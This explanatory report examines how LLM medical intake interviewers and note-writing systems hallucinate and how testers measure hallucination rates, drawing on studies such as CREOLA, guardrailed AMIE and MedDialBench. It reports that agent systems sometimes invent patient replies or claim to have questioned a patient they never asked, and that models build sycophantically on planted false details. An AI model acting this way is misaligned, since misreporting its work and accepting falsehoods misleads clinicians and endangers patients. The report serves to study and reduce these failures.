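A language model processes a conversation as one continuous text. After asking a question, the model should produce a marker that ends its turn, and the software then waits for the patient to reply. If the model omits the marker, it may write the patient's answer itself, because an answer is the most likely text to follow a question. Models trained for conversation usually stop correctly. The risk is greater in *agent* systems, where a model carries out a series of steps without a person in between and may report that it has questioned the patient when it has not.

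*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested the agent system OpenManus on simulated cases in which it had to collect the information itself. The researchers counted invented patient statements and invented measurement results as hallucinations. They found 728, an average of 3.4 per case, with at least one in 97.2% of cases. A second model, Llama 4, filtered out 532 of them. The other 196 affected the diagnosis in 69.6% of cases. With medical instructions and extra tools, the system produced 461 hallucinations, and those that passed the filter affected 36.0% of cases.

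This is the highest rate among the six ways, but it doesn't apply directly to a clinic's intake app. The total includes measurements as well as patient statements, so the number of invented replies is lower by an unknown amount. An agent that plans its own steps also has many more chances to skip the patient than an app that waits for someone to type. Invented replies also occur outside such agents, and a Japanese stroke benchmark counts replies that the interviewer filled in itself.

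Checking a note against the transcript may not catch a reply the model invented. If the software saves everything the model produces as the transcript, the line about paracetamol will appear there as the woman's own words, and a reviewer will mark the note as supported. The remedy is simpler than the others. The software can stop the model at the end of its question and record as the patient's words only what arrived from the patient's device. Asking more questions would not help, because each one gives the model another opportunity to answer for the patient.

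### Earlier answers that disappear or change

Early in the interview, the woman says she used to take tablets for high blood pressure but stopped in the spring. Ten questions later, the interviewer asks whether her blood pressure tablets make her feel worse in the morning, as if she still took them. If she misses the mistake and simply says no, the note may list a medicine she no longer takes, and a clinician may blame it for the dizziness.

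At every turn, the software sends the model the conversation so far, and the model writes the next question from that text. When the conversation becomes long, some systems drop or summarize the early turns, which can lose details. Even with the full text, a model can overlook an answer or attribute it to the wrong person, for example by treating a mother's stroke as the patient's.

Shi and colleagues first simulated a patient using a model that received the whole case but only the recent part of the conversation. During pilot interviews, it invented medical history and changed its earlier answers. They then gave each patient about 200 stored memories, and the software retrieved the five most relevant before each reply. The new patients matched their cases on 18 of 20 facts, but one still reported drinking wine occasionally although the case specified no alcohol. When an answer seems to have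 changed during a test, the error may therefore come from the simulated patient rather than the interviewer.

The closest available figure for interviewers is the rate of repeated questions. Niu and colleagues' judge recorded a repetition when a model asked for information the patient had already given, but not when it was clarifying a vague answer. The rates ranged from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 52% for HuatuoGPT-o1. Newer models repeated questions much less often than older ones from the same developer.

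| Developer | Older model | Repeated questions | Newer model | Repeated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 10% | GPT-5.5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 16% | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 6% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | 38% | Qwen3.5-397B | 2% |

A repeated question suggests that the model lost track of the answer, but it is only indirect evidence of hallucination. It may even be useful, because it gives the patient a chance to repeat the fact correctly. The repetition rate does not capture a more dangerous error, in which the model alters an answer and never asks about it again. The interviews also lasted no more than 15 turns, so they are weak evidence about an interview of 40. This limit matters for any plan to ask more questions, because each added exchange lengthens the text in which the model has to find earlier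 answers.

### The patient supplies a false detail

Near the end, the woman says an ear specialist has diagnosed Ménière's disease, a disorder of the inner ear that causes attacks of dizziness and hearing loss. The specialist had only mentioned it as a possibility. The interviewer asks how long she has had the hearing loss that comes with it, and then which treatments she has tried. A more careful interviewer would have asked exactly what the specialist said and what tests they did.

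Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, measured how often models build on a false detail. They wrote 300 short medical cases, each with one invented item, and collected 5,400 responses from six models. The inventions included a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info*). A response counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented item. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82.7% across models (Medical Economics, 2025). Warning the models in the prompt that some information might be false cut the average rate from 66% to 44%.

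A follow-up study, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), found that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a single warning prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%, which suggests that it could recognize most of the invented details but did not question them by default. Both studies used invented terms that a patient is unlikely to produce. A real patient is more likely to misremember a real test or overstate a diagnosis, and such errors contain no strange word for the model to recognize.

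*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,103 questions that real people had posted on an online forum, each containing a false assumption that a clinician had corrected in reply, and tested models on 100 of them. One person, for example, had found a small lump and asked about lymphoma treatment without having been diagnosed. GPT-5 addressed at least one false assumption in 88% of its answers but still went along with a false assumption in 73%, typically by correcting the person and then giving the advice they had asked for. Claude Opus 4.5 went along with one in 60%. Even when the researchers told the models exactly which assumptions were false, GPT-5 went along with them in 60% of answers and Claude Opus 4.5 in 33%, so recognizing a false detail is evidently not enough to stop a model from building on it.

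Some would not call any of this hallucination by the interviewer, because the false detail came from the patient. Under the definition used for patient facts, they are partly right. "Patient reports a diagnosis of Ménière's disease" is supported, because the woman said so. If the interviewer adds "with hearing loss", which she never mentioned, the addition is a hallucination. Omar and colleagues' rates do not separate the two, and they also include explanations of what an invented test means, which are errors about medicine. Their figures are therefore best read as measuring how uncritically models accept what they are told. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* uses the word "sycophantic" for a related tendency, in which models comply with illogical medical requests although they have the knowledge to reject them.

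*MedDialBench* shows how such acceptance affects a diagnosis and whether questioning can prevent it. In its 7,225 dialogues, Claude Opus 4.5 played the patients, and the interviewing models had up to 20 turns. Some patients invented symptoms or gave false and contradictory details, while others withheld facts unless the interviewer asked directly.

| Model | Average turns, cooperative patient | Correct, cooperative patient | Correct, patient withholds | Correct, patient invents |
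|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.9 | 90.6% | 76.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 82.4% | 74.1% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4 | 77.6% | 68.2% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.2 | 74.1% | 62.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 12.3 | 69.4% | 63.5% | 49.4% |

Patients who invented facts reduced accuracy by 19 to 31 points, and patients who withheld facts reduced it by 6 to 14. The models collected nearly as many of the true facts from patients who invented things as from cooperative ones, so the drop in accuracy came from the false facts they also collected. Luo and colleagues conclude that thorough questioning can recover what a patient withholds but can't correct what a patient invents, and that the interviewer needs an outside check such as test results or medical records.

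The first half of that conclusion has reasonable support. When patients both withheld facts and tried to control the conversation, coverage fell less for the two models that asked the most questions. Support for the second half is weaker. The researchers did not vary the number of questions for any one model, so the effect of questioning can't be separated from other differences between the five models. GPT-5.4, which took 17.5 turns on average, lost the least accuracy to invention. But DeepSeek V3.2 took more turns and lost about as much as Qwen 3.5 Plus, which took 12.3.

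Two of the cases suggest that the choice of question matters more than the number. One patient had a dangerous reaction to the antipsychotic haloperidol, but also invented a headache and a sore neck, which together with the real fever looked like meningitis. Four of the five models diagnosed meningitis. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about medicines, learned that the patient took haloperidol, and correctly diagnosed the reaction. The other patient had vertigo set off by changes in head position, but withheld that fact and exaggerated how long the attack had lasted. Four models diagnosed a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. Qwen 3.5 Plus asked whether the attack had started when the patient rolled over in bed, and the patient said it had.

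## How unsupported facts arise when the answers are written up

An interviewer can ask good questions, get true answers and still write a false note. The man with chest pain gave a full smoking history, but the model wrote "never smoked" in his note. To write a note, the model selects parts of the conversation, shortens them, translates them into medical language and sorts them under headings. Each step can introduce an error. Asking more questions doesn't prevent these errors, because they occur after the patient has answered.

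### How the format of a note invites errors

Most note templates have a heading for allergies. Doctors usually fill such headings in, so a model trained on similar notes will probably write an entry even if nobody asked the patient about allergies.

Fox and colleagues audited commercial AI scribes and found many cases where the scribes had filled gaps in a recording with unsupported facts. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe named the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note listed an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. An intake app would rarely make these particular mistakes, because it gets the patient's name from the booking form and the answers in writing. But if the app never asks about allergies, it leaves the same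 kind of gap as an inaudible answer.

"No known drug allergies" is especially easy to add without support, because doctors write it so often that it looks like a neutral default. Some prompts also encourage it. One prompt in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) included the rule "Always document if drug allergies are present or not", but also banned anything not mentioned in the transcript. If nobody raised allergies, the model can follow both rules only by writing that they were not discussed.

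The prompt for GPT-5.4 in *AegisVox* (2026) is safer because it allows empty sections and requires an exact quotation from the transcript for every entry. "No known drug allergies" would fail because there would be nothing to quote. Software can easily check that a quotation is in the transcript, but not that it supports the entry. The model could still quote the chest-pain patient's words about quitting as support for "never smoked", though a reader would quickly see the mismatch.

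### When shortening changes the meaning

Words such as "about", "maybe" and "next week" are easy to cut from a summary, but cutting them can turn a guess or a plan into a definite fact. These examples come from Fox and colleagues' audit.

| In the consultation | In the note | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| An electrocardiogram still to be arranged | Electrocardiogram performed that day | A plan became an event |
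| A choice between two antibiotics | Two prescriptions | An option became a decision |
| "Last December" | December 2025, which conflicts with the patient's stated age | A vague date became exact |
| Cancer in the mother's mother | Cancer in the mother | The illness moved to another relative |
| A temperature the patient took at home | 13.7 °C, among the vital signs | A report became a measurement, with an impossible value |
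| A thumb splint, which the clinician at once replaced with a wrist brace | Thumb splint applied | The correction disappeared |

Such errors are easy to miss because each entry has some basis in the conversation. Some conversions are harmless, though. The scribes also turned "yesterday" into a calendar date, which is reasonable for an app that records the date of the interview.

A model may also add details that the format normally includes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives the example of a patient whose headaches have improved on "the new medication". The note lists the medicine as amitriptyline, 50 mg nightly. Medicine lists normally include a name, a dose and a schedule, but the conversation contained none of these.

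### What the CREOLA study counted

Asgari and colleagues measured such errors with CREOLA, their framework for grading mistakes in notes. They worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product writes clinical notes. In most of their 18 experiments, they varied the prompt or the steps GPT-4 followed to write the note. Each experiment covered 25 consultations, mainly mock primary-care appointments between clinicians and actors. The company recruited 50 doctors as reviewers. Two reviewers checked each note sentence by sentence against its transcript, and the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

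| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors among these | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |

The two percentages have different denominators, so comparing them understates how much more common omissions were. There were nine omissions for every hallucination, and about two hallucinated sentences for every five notes. A hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

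An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. The researchers then graded the risk from major errors by combining how often an error occurred with the worst harm it might cause. The harm scale had five levels, ranging from a brief upset or minor injury to one patient to death or permanent incapacity in several patients.

In CREOLA, a hallucination is any statement in the note that the transcript does not support, including statements about the doctor's advice. Of the 191 hallucinations, 43% were fabrications and 30% negated a relevant fact. Another 17% mixed up unrelated topics, and 10% gave a cause that nobody had stated.

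Major hallucinations were most common in the plan (21%), followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). These percentages appear to be shares of all 191 hallucinations, which would put about 40 of the 84 major ones in the plan and about 10 in the symptoms. In these consultations, the plan recorded what a doctor had decided and told the patient. A model that interviews patients but leaves decisions to a clinician has no such advice to misreport, so the errors in the symptoms better indicate its risks.

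### Which prompts helped and which did harm

The 1.47% figure is an average over different experiments, so it does not describe any one system. In one experiment, clinicians wrote the notes being tested, and in another, the model had to repair a deliberately bad note. The differences between prompts are more informative than the average.

| How GPT-4 wrote the notes | Hallucinations in 25 notes | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
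|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt (experiment 3) | 4 major, 5 minor | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt with new style rules (experiment 8) | 1 major, some minor | 10 | 74 |
| List of facts first, then the note (experiment 5) | 25 major, 29 minor | 47 | 188 |
| Fixed form, first version (experiment 6) | 4 in total | 61 | 130 |
| Fixed form, final version (experiment 11) | 3 in total, 2 of them major | 0 | 54 |

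Experiment 8 used new style rules that required GPT-4 to include important negatives and preserve quantities, and a new template that required it to mark a problem's status as unknown if the transcript did not give one. Omissions fell clearly, but the drop in major hallucinations from four to one could easily be chance. Because several instructions changed at once, their effects can't be separated.

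The worst result came when GPT-4 first extracted a list of single facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. Hallucinations rose from 9 to 54, more than a quarter of the total across the 18 experiments. Facts on a list have probably lost some of their context, and any mistake in the list carries over into the note. An interviewer that summarizes as it goes and then writes the note from those summaries runs a similar risk.

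The fixed forms had many fields, and GPT-4 had to fill in every one. But the prompt told it to enter "[NOT MENTIONED]" for anything missing from the transcript, and the final version produced only three hallucinations. A form with many fields therefore need not lead a model to invent facts if the model is allowed to mark information as missing.

These results come from a 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers also compared the prompts on the same transcripts they used to improve them, so the best prompts may do worse on new conversations.

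In *When Reasoning Hurts*, Faisal (2026) had three models write notes for 326 conversations with their reasoning mode on and off. In this mode, a model works through a problem before it answers. Two model judges scored GPT-5.4's notes about 0.8 and 1.1 points lower on a five-point scale when reasoning was on. Automatic scores for the other two models hardly changed. The judges' scores combine accuracy with coverage and organization, so they do not show that reasoning caused more hallucinations, but they suggest that a setting which helps with diagnosis can make the notes worse.

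### Guardrailed AMIE and the clinicians

People also make mistakes when they write up a history. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, compared people with guardrailed AMIE, a Google system that takes the history by text chat and leaves diagnosis and advice to a physician. The system runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash and has three components. One interviews the patient, another checks each message for medical advice before the patient sees it, and the third writes the note from the full transcript under fixed headings, entering "N/A" where the transcript has no information for a heading.

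Actors played each of 60 cases three times: once with AMIE, once with a primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants often work under a physician's oversight. All the clinicians had to withhold advice, as AMIE did, and then write a note and a message to the patient. More experienced physicians reviewed each note alongside its transcript, edited the note and decided whether to send the message. A separate study tested AMIE with real clinic patients.

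Vedadi and colleagues describe AMIE's rate of *confabulation*, their word for invented or mistaken content, as similar to the clinicians' rate of misremembering. They list 12.5%, 21% and 14.3% without saying what these are percentages of. The figures fit as shares of the cases in which the reviewing physician accepted the message to the patient. They can't be shares of all 60 cases, because none corresponds to a whole number of cases.

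| Who took the history and wrote the note | Rate | Accepted cases | Cases with an error, if these are the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrailed AMIE | 12.5% | 56 | 7 |
| Primary care physicians | 21% | 48 | 10 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 14.3% | 56 | 8 |

The match also supports this order of the groups, since only the primary care physicians had 48 accepted cases. If this reading is right, the rates are shares of cases with an error, not of sentences or facts, so they can't be compared directly with CREOLA's 1.47%. The differences between the groups are at most three cases and could easily be due to chance.

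The rates may also be too low. The researchers used Gemini to sort the reviewing physicians' edits into types, one of which was removing a confabulation. If the rates come from that analysis, they include only errors that a reviewer noticed and removed.

At least one error in the count was an omission rather than a hallucination in the sense used here. AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely, which distorted the assessment.

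The clinicians could reread the transcript while writing, so "misremembering" doesn't quite describe their errors either. In a printed example, the patient had lost 2 to 3 kg over the past month, but the clinician wrote that she had lost it over three months. The same note says "No history of malignancy", although the clinician had asked only whether she had other health problems, so people too evidently record negatives they didn't ask about.

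### Comparing the model's errors with human ones

Written histories normally contain some errors, so mistakes in a model's notes do not by themselves show that the model is worse than a clinician. The comparison depends on whether the model's errors are more frequent, more harmful or harder to notice.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI notes or clinicians' notes contain more hallucinations. In CREOLA's comparison, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study from another vendor with the opposite result. In that study, Palm and colleagues (2025) found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes. The AI notes averaged 4.67 out of 5 for accuracy and the clinicians' notes 4.83,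 but the AI notes scored higher overall.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians to rate 356 AI-drafted notes on their own visits. The physicians found hallucinations in 41 drafts (11.5%) and omissions in 64 (18%). They rated nine of the hallucinations and seven of the omissions as a serious risk if uncorrected. This agrees with CREOLA's finding that a single hallucination tends to be more dangerous than a single omission. Neither result shows whether a model's hallucinations are more dangerous than a clinician's.

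Errors may be harder to notice when a model has conducted the interview, and this is the strongest reason for concern. In Taylor and colleagues' study, physicians typically checked a draft about four hours after the visit and could compare it with what they remembered. Even so, physicians in the pilot left 14.9% of 960 drafts unedited, though some of those may have needed no changes. A clinician reading a note from a model-led interview has only the transcript to compare it with.

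Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers in the AMIE study, who had the transcript, consistently corrected confabulations. But independent physicians judged that the reviewers had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of cases. AMIE's notes were also much longer than the clinicians' and took slightly longer to review. Longer notes give reviewers more statements to check, and a rate per case does not adjust for length.

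The patient can catch errors that can't be seen in the transcript. Before ending an interview, AMIE summarizes the information it has gathered and asks the patient to correct it. One woman with stomach pain responded by adding that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding. But she did not point out that the summary had also omitted her ibuprofen, which can cause stomach ulcers.

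## How to measure a hallucination rate with simulated patients

A hallucination rate depends on the interviewer and on four choices the tester makes: who plays the patient, what counts as the truth, who grades the output, and which unit the errors are divided by. Any of these choices can change the rate severalfold for the same interviewer.

### Who plays the patient

The simulated patient can be a physician, an actor or a language model. Physicians and actors are expensive and hard to schedule. The study of guardrailed AMIE used actors for 60 cases. *TeleMedBench* compared 36 configurations on 579 cases, or roughly 20,000 consultations, and a study of that size is practical only with a language model as the patient.

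Whoever plays the patient will face questions that the case doesn't answer. An actor may guess, and a physician may answer as a typical patient with that disease would. A model playing the patient may do either, thousands of times. If the interviewer records such an answer correctly, a tester who compares the note with the case will still count it as a hallucination.

In *MEDIQ*, Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) measured how often a simulated patient keeps to the facts of its case. They had GPT-3.5 play patients from 1,272 cases in three ways, split its replies into single statements, and calculated *factuality*, the percentage of statements that the patient's record supported. A separate relevance score measured how closely a reply matched the known answer to a question.

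| How the simulated patient produced its replies | Factuality | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| It received the record and the question, with no further instructions | 55.9 | 75.5 |
| It also had instructions to answer truthfully from the record, or not at all | 62.8 | 78.6 |
| It selected its reply from a list of single facts taken from the record | 89.1 | 79.9 |

Without instructions, GPT-3.5 sometimes answered only "yes" or "no", which the scoring could not match to a fact in the record, so the first score does not mean that 44% of the statements were inventions. With instructions, it sometimes gave inferences instead of the recorded facts. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest. But restricting the replies helped far more than instructing the model, and some newer simulators restrict them further. In *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues,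 2026), one model writes patient-like replies for every item in a case before any interview, and a second model only chooses among them during the interview. Physicians can therefore check the replies in advance, and every interviewer gets replies from the same set.

By contrast, Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *PATIENTSIM*, let their simulated patients answer questions that the case didn't cover, because constant refusals would limit the conversation. The cases came from real hospital records, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each sentence. With Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model they tested, 1.9% of the sentences that touched on the case contradicted it and the rest agreed with it. But 38.7% of the patient's informative sentences contained at least one detail that the case lacked. Across all eight models, this share ranged from 32% to 49%.

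Four clinicians rated the plausibility of Llama's additions at 3.91 out of 4 on average. That plausibility is a strength in a simulator for training medical students, but in a test of hallucination it means nobody can recognize the additions without checking the case.

Later simulators seem to add less unsupported information, although each study counts it differently. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), a model judge labelled 96.6% of 8,210 medical concepts accurate, 1.1% inaccurate and 2.3% unsupported. The last figure is uncertain because the judge agreed only moderately with human annotators about which concepts were unsupported (an F1 score of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). Experts who checked the simulated psychiatric patients in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) found unsupported facts in 2 of 30 cases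 when the model worked from the raw case, and in 1 of 30 when it worked from a generated profile. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The rule for handling details missing from the case matters as much as the choice of model. *TeleMedBench* normally treats them as unknown. Its simulated patient may fill in a small detail only when a real patient would obviously know the answer, and may never invent test results, image findings or past care. *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviews, also counts it as a breach when the patient confirms a fact that the doctor suggested but the case doesn't contain. Without that rule, a test could miss the harm done by leading questions.

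Testers can check the simulated patient for hallucinations in the same way as the interviewer. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians reviewed 32 interviews, two from each of the 16 models under test. They judged whether each of the patient's replies was consistent with the source record and whether a real patient could have said it. Sampling from every interviewer is sensible because the simulated patient may invent different things depending on the questions asked. *MentalHospital* (2026) gives the simulated patient its own hallucination rate, which a tester could publish beside the interviewer's.

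Such checks still don't show that real people would answer the same way. *The Average Patient* (2026) criticizes benchmarks for psychiatric simulators because they measure whether a transcript looks plausible to a rater but don't compare the answers with those of real respondents.

### Transcript or case record

A tester using a simulated patient can check a model's statement against either the transcript or the hidden case record. The two checks can give the same statement opposite labels, as in this fictional interview with a man who has stomach pain.

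| Fact in the note | What the transcript contains | What the case record contains | Judged by transcript | Judged by record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug allergies | "No, no allergies to any medicines" | Penicillin causes a rash | Supported | Contradicted |
| Never smoked | The interviewer never asked | Never smoked | Unsupported | Supported |
| Two glasses of wine every evening | "Two glasses of wine every evening" | Nothing about alcohol | Supported | Unsupported |
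| Takes ibuprofen daily | "Ibuprofen, every day" | Daily ibuprofen | Supported | Supported |

The hallucination rate is 25% when measured against the transcript and 50% when measured against the record, and no error counts under both standards. The simulated patient caused both of the errors found by checking the record. The interviewer's only error was a guess about smoking, which only the transcript check catches because the guess happened to be right.

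The transcript is a better standard than the patient's record for judging the interviewer's hallucinations. In *TeleMedBench*, the judges see only the dialogue and the evidence that the interviewer obtained. If a tester uses the record instead, the simulated patient's errors are counted as the interviewer's and can outnumber the interviewer's own. In *A Patient Simulation Framework*, 3.4% of concepts were inaccurate or unsupported, so an interviewer that copied 40 concepts perfectly would appear to have hallucinated 1.4 of them on average. With the patient in *PATIENTSIM*, about 15 of 40 perfectly copied sentences would contain something that isn't in the case.

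Comparing the record with the transcript is still necessary to measure how closely the simulated patient followed the record and how much of the case the interviewer uncovered. The comparison can also reveal errors that can't be seen in the transcript alone, such as the dizzy woman's apparent agreement that standing up was the cause.

A clinician's note is a third possible standard, but a poor one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* checked 98 such notes from two public collections against their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Most discrepancies in the first collection were missing facts, some of which a clinician might reasonably leave out of a short note. If the note were the standard, a model that correctly recorded one of these facts would seem to have invented it.

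### What a model judge catches and misses

Clinicians can grade a few dozen interviews, but a test with thousands needs a language model as the judge. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* measured which errors such judges detect, using pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The flawed note omitted a fact from the transcript in 293 pairs and added or altered one in 202.

The eight judge designs tested differed in whether the judge looked only for unsupported content or also for missing content, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether it graded the note once or eight times. The main measure was how often the judge rated the flawed note below the correct version, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.50. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

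The researchers explain convincingly that a judge can look up an added statement in the transcript, but an omission leaves no text to check. When the judges were given one note at a time, as they would be in practice, none of the designs was useful for detecting omissions. One flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of the complete notes. Rewording the prompt and asking repeatedly did not solve the problem.

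What helped was to list the facts in the transcript first and then check whether each one was in the note. The researchers tested two versions of this remedy:

- In the first version, a model listed the facts without seeing the note, further steps graded their importance, and a judge checked them one by one. It flagged a note if any critical fact was missing. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones.
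- In the second version, a single prompt told the judge to list and check the facts itself, with plenty of room for reasoning. It caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost per note. However, it gave only a score, without naming the missing fact.

Even the better detector missed nearly two thirds of the notes with an omission. In the 57 cases where the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere, the first version caught none and the second caught four.

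Simulated patients make the list of facts easier to build, because the case record already contains most of them. The tester only needs to remove the facts that the patient never revealed and add any that the patient made up. The judge should then give a separate verdict on each fact. When the researchers gave a judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. Separate verdicts on a similar list reached 0.79.

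Model judges detect hallucinations better than any other kind of error, but the scores of 0.79 to 0.94 overstate how well a judge will do in a real test, where it has no correct version of the same text for comparison. The researchers also ran one of the best judge designs on single medical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors. It caught 51.3% of the texts with an error when set to wrongly flag 10% of the correct ones. It would probably do better on an interview, where it would have a transcript to consult.

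A judge with these figures would distort the rate considerably. If *p* is the true share of notes with a hallucination, *d* the share of those notes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of correct notes that it wrongly flags, then

flagged share = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If 10% of the notes contain a hallucination, the judge will flag 0.10 × 0.513 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 14.1% of them, and nearly two thirds of those flags will be wrong. A tester can correct for this by having clinicians label a random sample of the notes, estimating *d* and *f* from it, and solving for the true share:

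*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

The correction is only as good as the clinicians' labels, and it becomes unstable when *d* is close to *f*.

The measured rate also depends on which model acts as the judge. In part of their audit of AI scribes, Fox and colleagues gave two models the same strict instructions and the same suspected errors in 115 notes. Claude Opus 5 upheld at least one error in 27.8% of the notes, and GPT-5.5 did so in 54.8%. Changing the judge between two experiments could therefore double or halve the measured rate, even if the interviewer stayed the same.

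### From sentences to notes

The CREOLA study found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, which sounds low. But a clinician reads whole notes, and a note has many sentences. If errors are independent, each sentence has a 98.53% chance of being free of hallucination, and the chance that a 40-sentence note contains at least one is

1 − 0.9853⁴⁰ = 1 − 0.553 ≈ 45%

A 20-sentence note has a 26% chance of containing at least one error, and an 80-sentence note has a 69% chance. A system that writes longer notes will therefore produce more notes with errors, even if its sentences are equally reliable.

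Errors are probably not independent, because one mistake can lead to others. If an interviewer wrongly records a heart attack in the history, it may repeat the error in the assessment and order a test because of it in the plan. *MedBench v5* (2026) separately measures whether a model makes an unsupported claim and whether that claim persists or becomes a premise for later reasoning. Some interviews are also harder than others, so their notes will have more errors.

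The percentage of sentences that are hallucinated doesn't determine the percentage of notes that contain a hallucination. At a sentence rate of 1.47%, 40-sentence notes would average 0.59 hallucinated sentences each. The share of notes affected could then be anywhere from 1.47%, if every sentence in those notes were hallucinated, to 59%, if no note had more than one hallucinated sentence.

Errors probably cluster in some notes, but Fox and colleagues' audit does not show how strongly. They verified 618 errors in 565 notes, an average of 1.09 per note. If those errors had been scattered at random, about two thirds of the notes would have had at least one, but only 31.3% did, and one note had 18. This comparison exaggerates the clustering because the audit sometimes counted the same error more than once. Estimates of the number of distinct errors range from 265 to 529, which would have affected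 between 37% and 61% of the notes if scattered at random. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the errors include omissions and come from three products of differing quality.

Testers can avoid the conversion by counting the affected notes directly. They should publish the share of notes affected, with the rate per fact and the average number of facts per note. They should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole interviews, as Fox and colleagues did with consultations, because ten errors in one interview are weaker evidence than one error in each of ten interviews.

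### Why published rates can't be ranked

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *MHB* some of the highest hallucination rates in the field, from 29.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 59.0% for Qwen3-235B. Their benchmark has 4,695 prepared conversations and questions about case reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro added traps to them, such as a nonexistent test or misleading advice earlier in a conversation, and wrote the requirements for a good answer. Physicians checked the material, and DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers. The hallucination rate is the share of the 20,288 requirements that a model failed to meet.

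A model can fail a requirement without inventing a fact about the patient. In one example, the user has severe chest pain, and an earlier reply has blamed stress and recommended rest at home. The model fails if it goes along with this dangerous advice. In another, the answer must discuss kidney function, so leaving it out counts toward the hallucination rate. The models also never had to conduct an interview.

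Even within this benchmark, the ranking of models depends on the task. On conversations, Llama 4 Scout did worst at 79.3% and Claude 4 Sonnet best at 16.5%. On case reports, Qwen3-235B did worst at 62.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro best at 32.3%.

The table compares this benchmark with other published rates.

| Source | Rate | What counts as an error | Unit | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREOLA | 1.47% | Anything the transcript does not support | Sentences in notes | Writing up mostly mock consultations |
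| Guardrailed AMIE | 12.5% | Invented or mistaken content | Probably cases with an accepted message | Interviewing actors and writing the note |
| *TeleMedBench* | Under 0.5% for 35 of 36 configurations | A definite, unsupported time, number, test result or medicine detail | Consultations | Interviewing a simulated patient |
| Fox and colleagues | 31.3% | Any verified error, including omissions | Notes | Writing up consultations led by clinicians |
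| Taylor and colleagues | 11.5% | A hallucination noticed by the physician who saw the patient | Draft notes | Writing up real visits |
| Shi and colleagues | 57% | A definite answer about a topic that never came up | Topics not raised | Filling in a form after an interview |
| Omar and colleagues | 50% to 82.7% | Elaborating on a planted false detail | Responses | Responding to a short written case |
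| Lu and colleagues | 29.1% to 59.0% | Failing a requirement linked to a planted trap | Requirements | Continuing a conversation or answering a question about a case report |

The 20-fold difference between the rates for CREOLA's version of GPT-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet does not measure their relative reliability, because GPT-4 was writing ordinary notes while Claude was answering questions designed to cause mistakes. The table also does not show that the scribes in Fox and colleagues' audit are worse than GPT-4. Depending on the length of the notes and how the errors cluster, GPT-4's sentence rate of 1.47% could correspond to roughly the same share of affected notes as in the audit.

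The hallucination rate for a single interview can vary widely depending on how it is measured. In the note about the man with chest pain, two of the 11 sentences are hallucinations, so the rate is 18% per sentence and 100% per note. Under *TeleMedBench*'s rule for severe fabrications in the dialogue, the rate is zero because the interviewer never said either hallucination to the patient.

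## How to test whether more questions reduce hallucination

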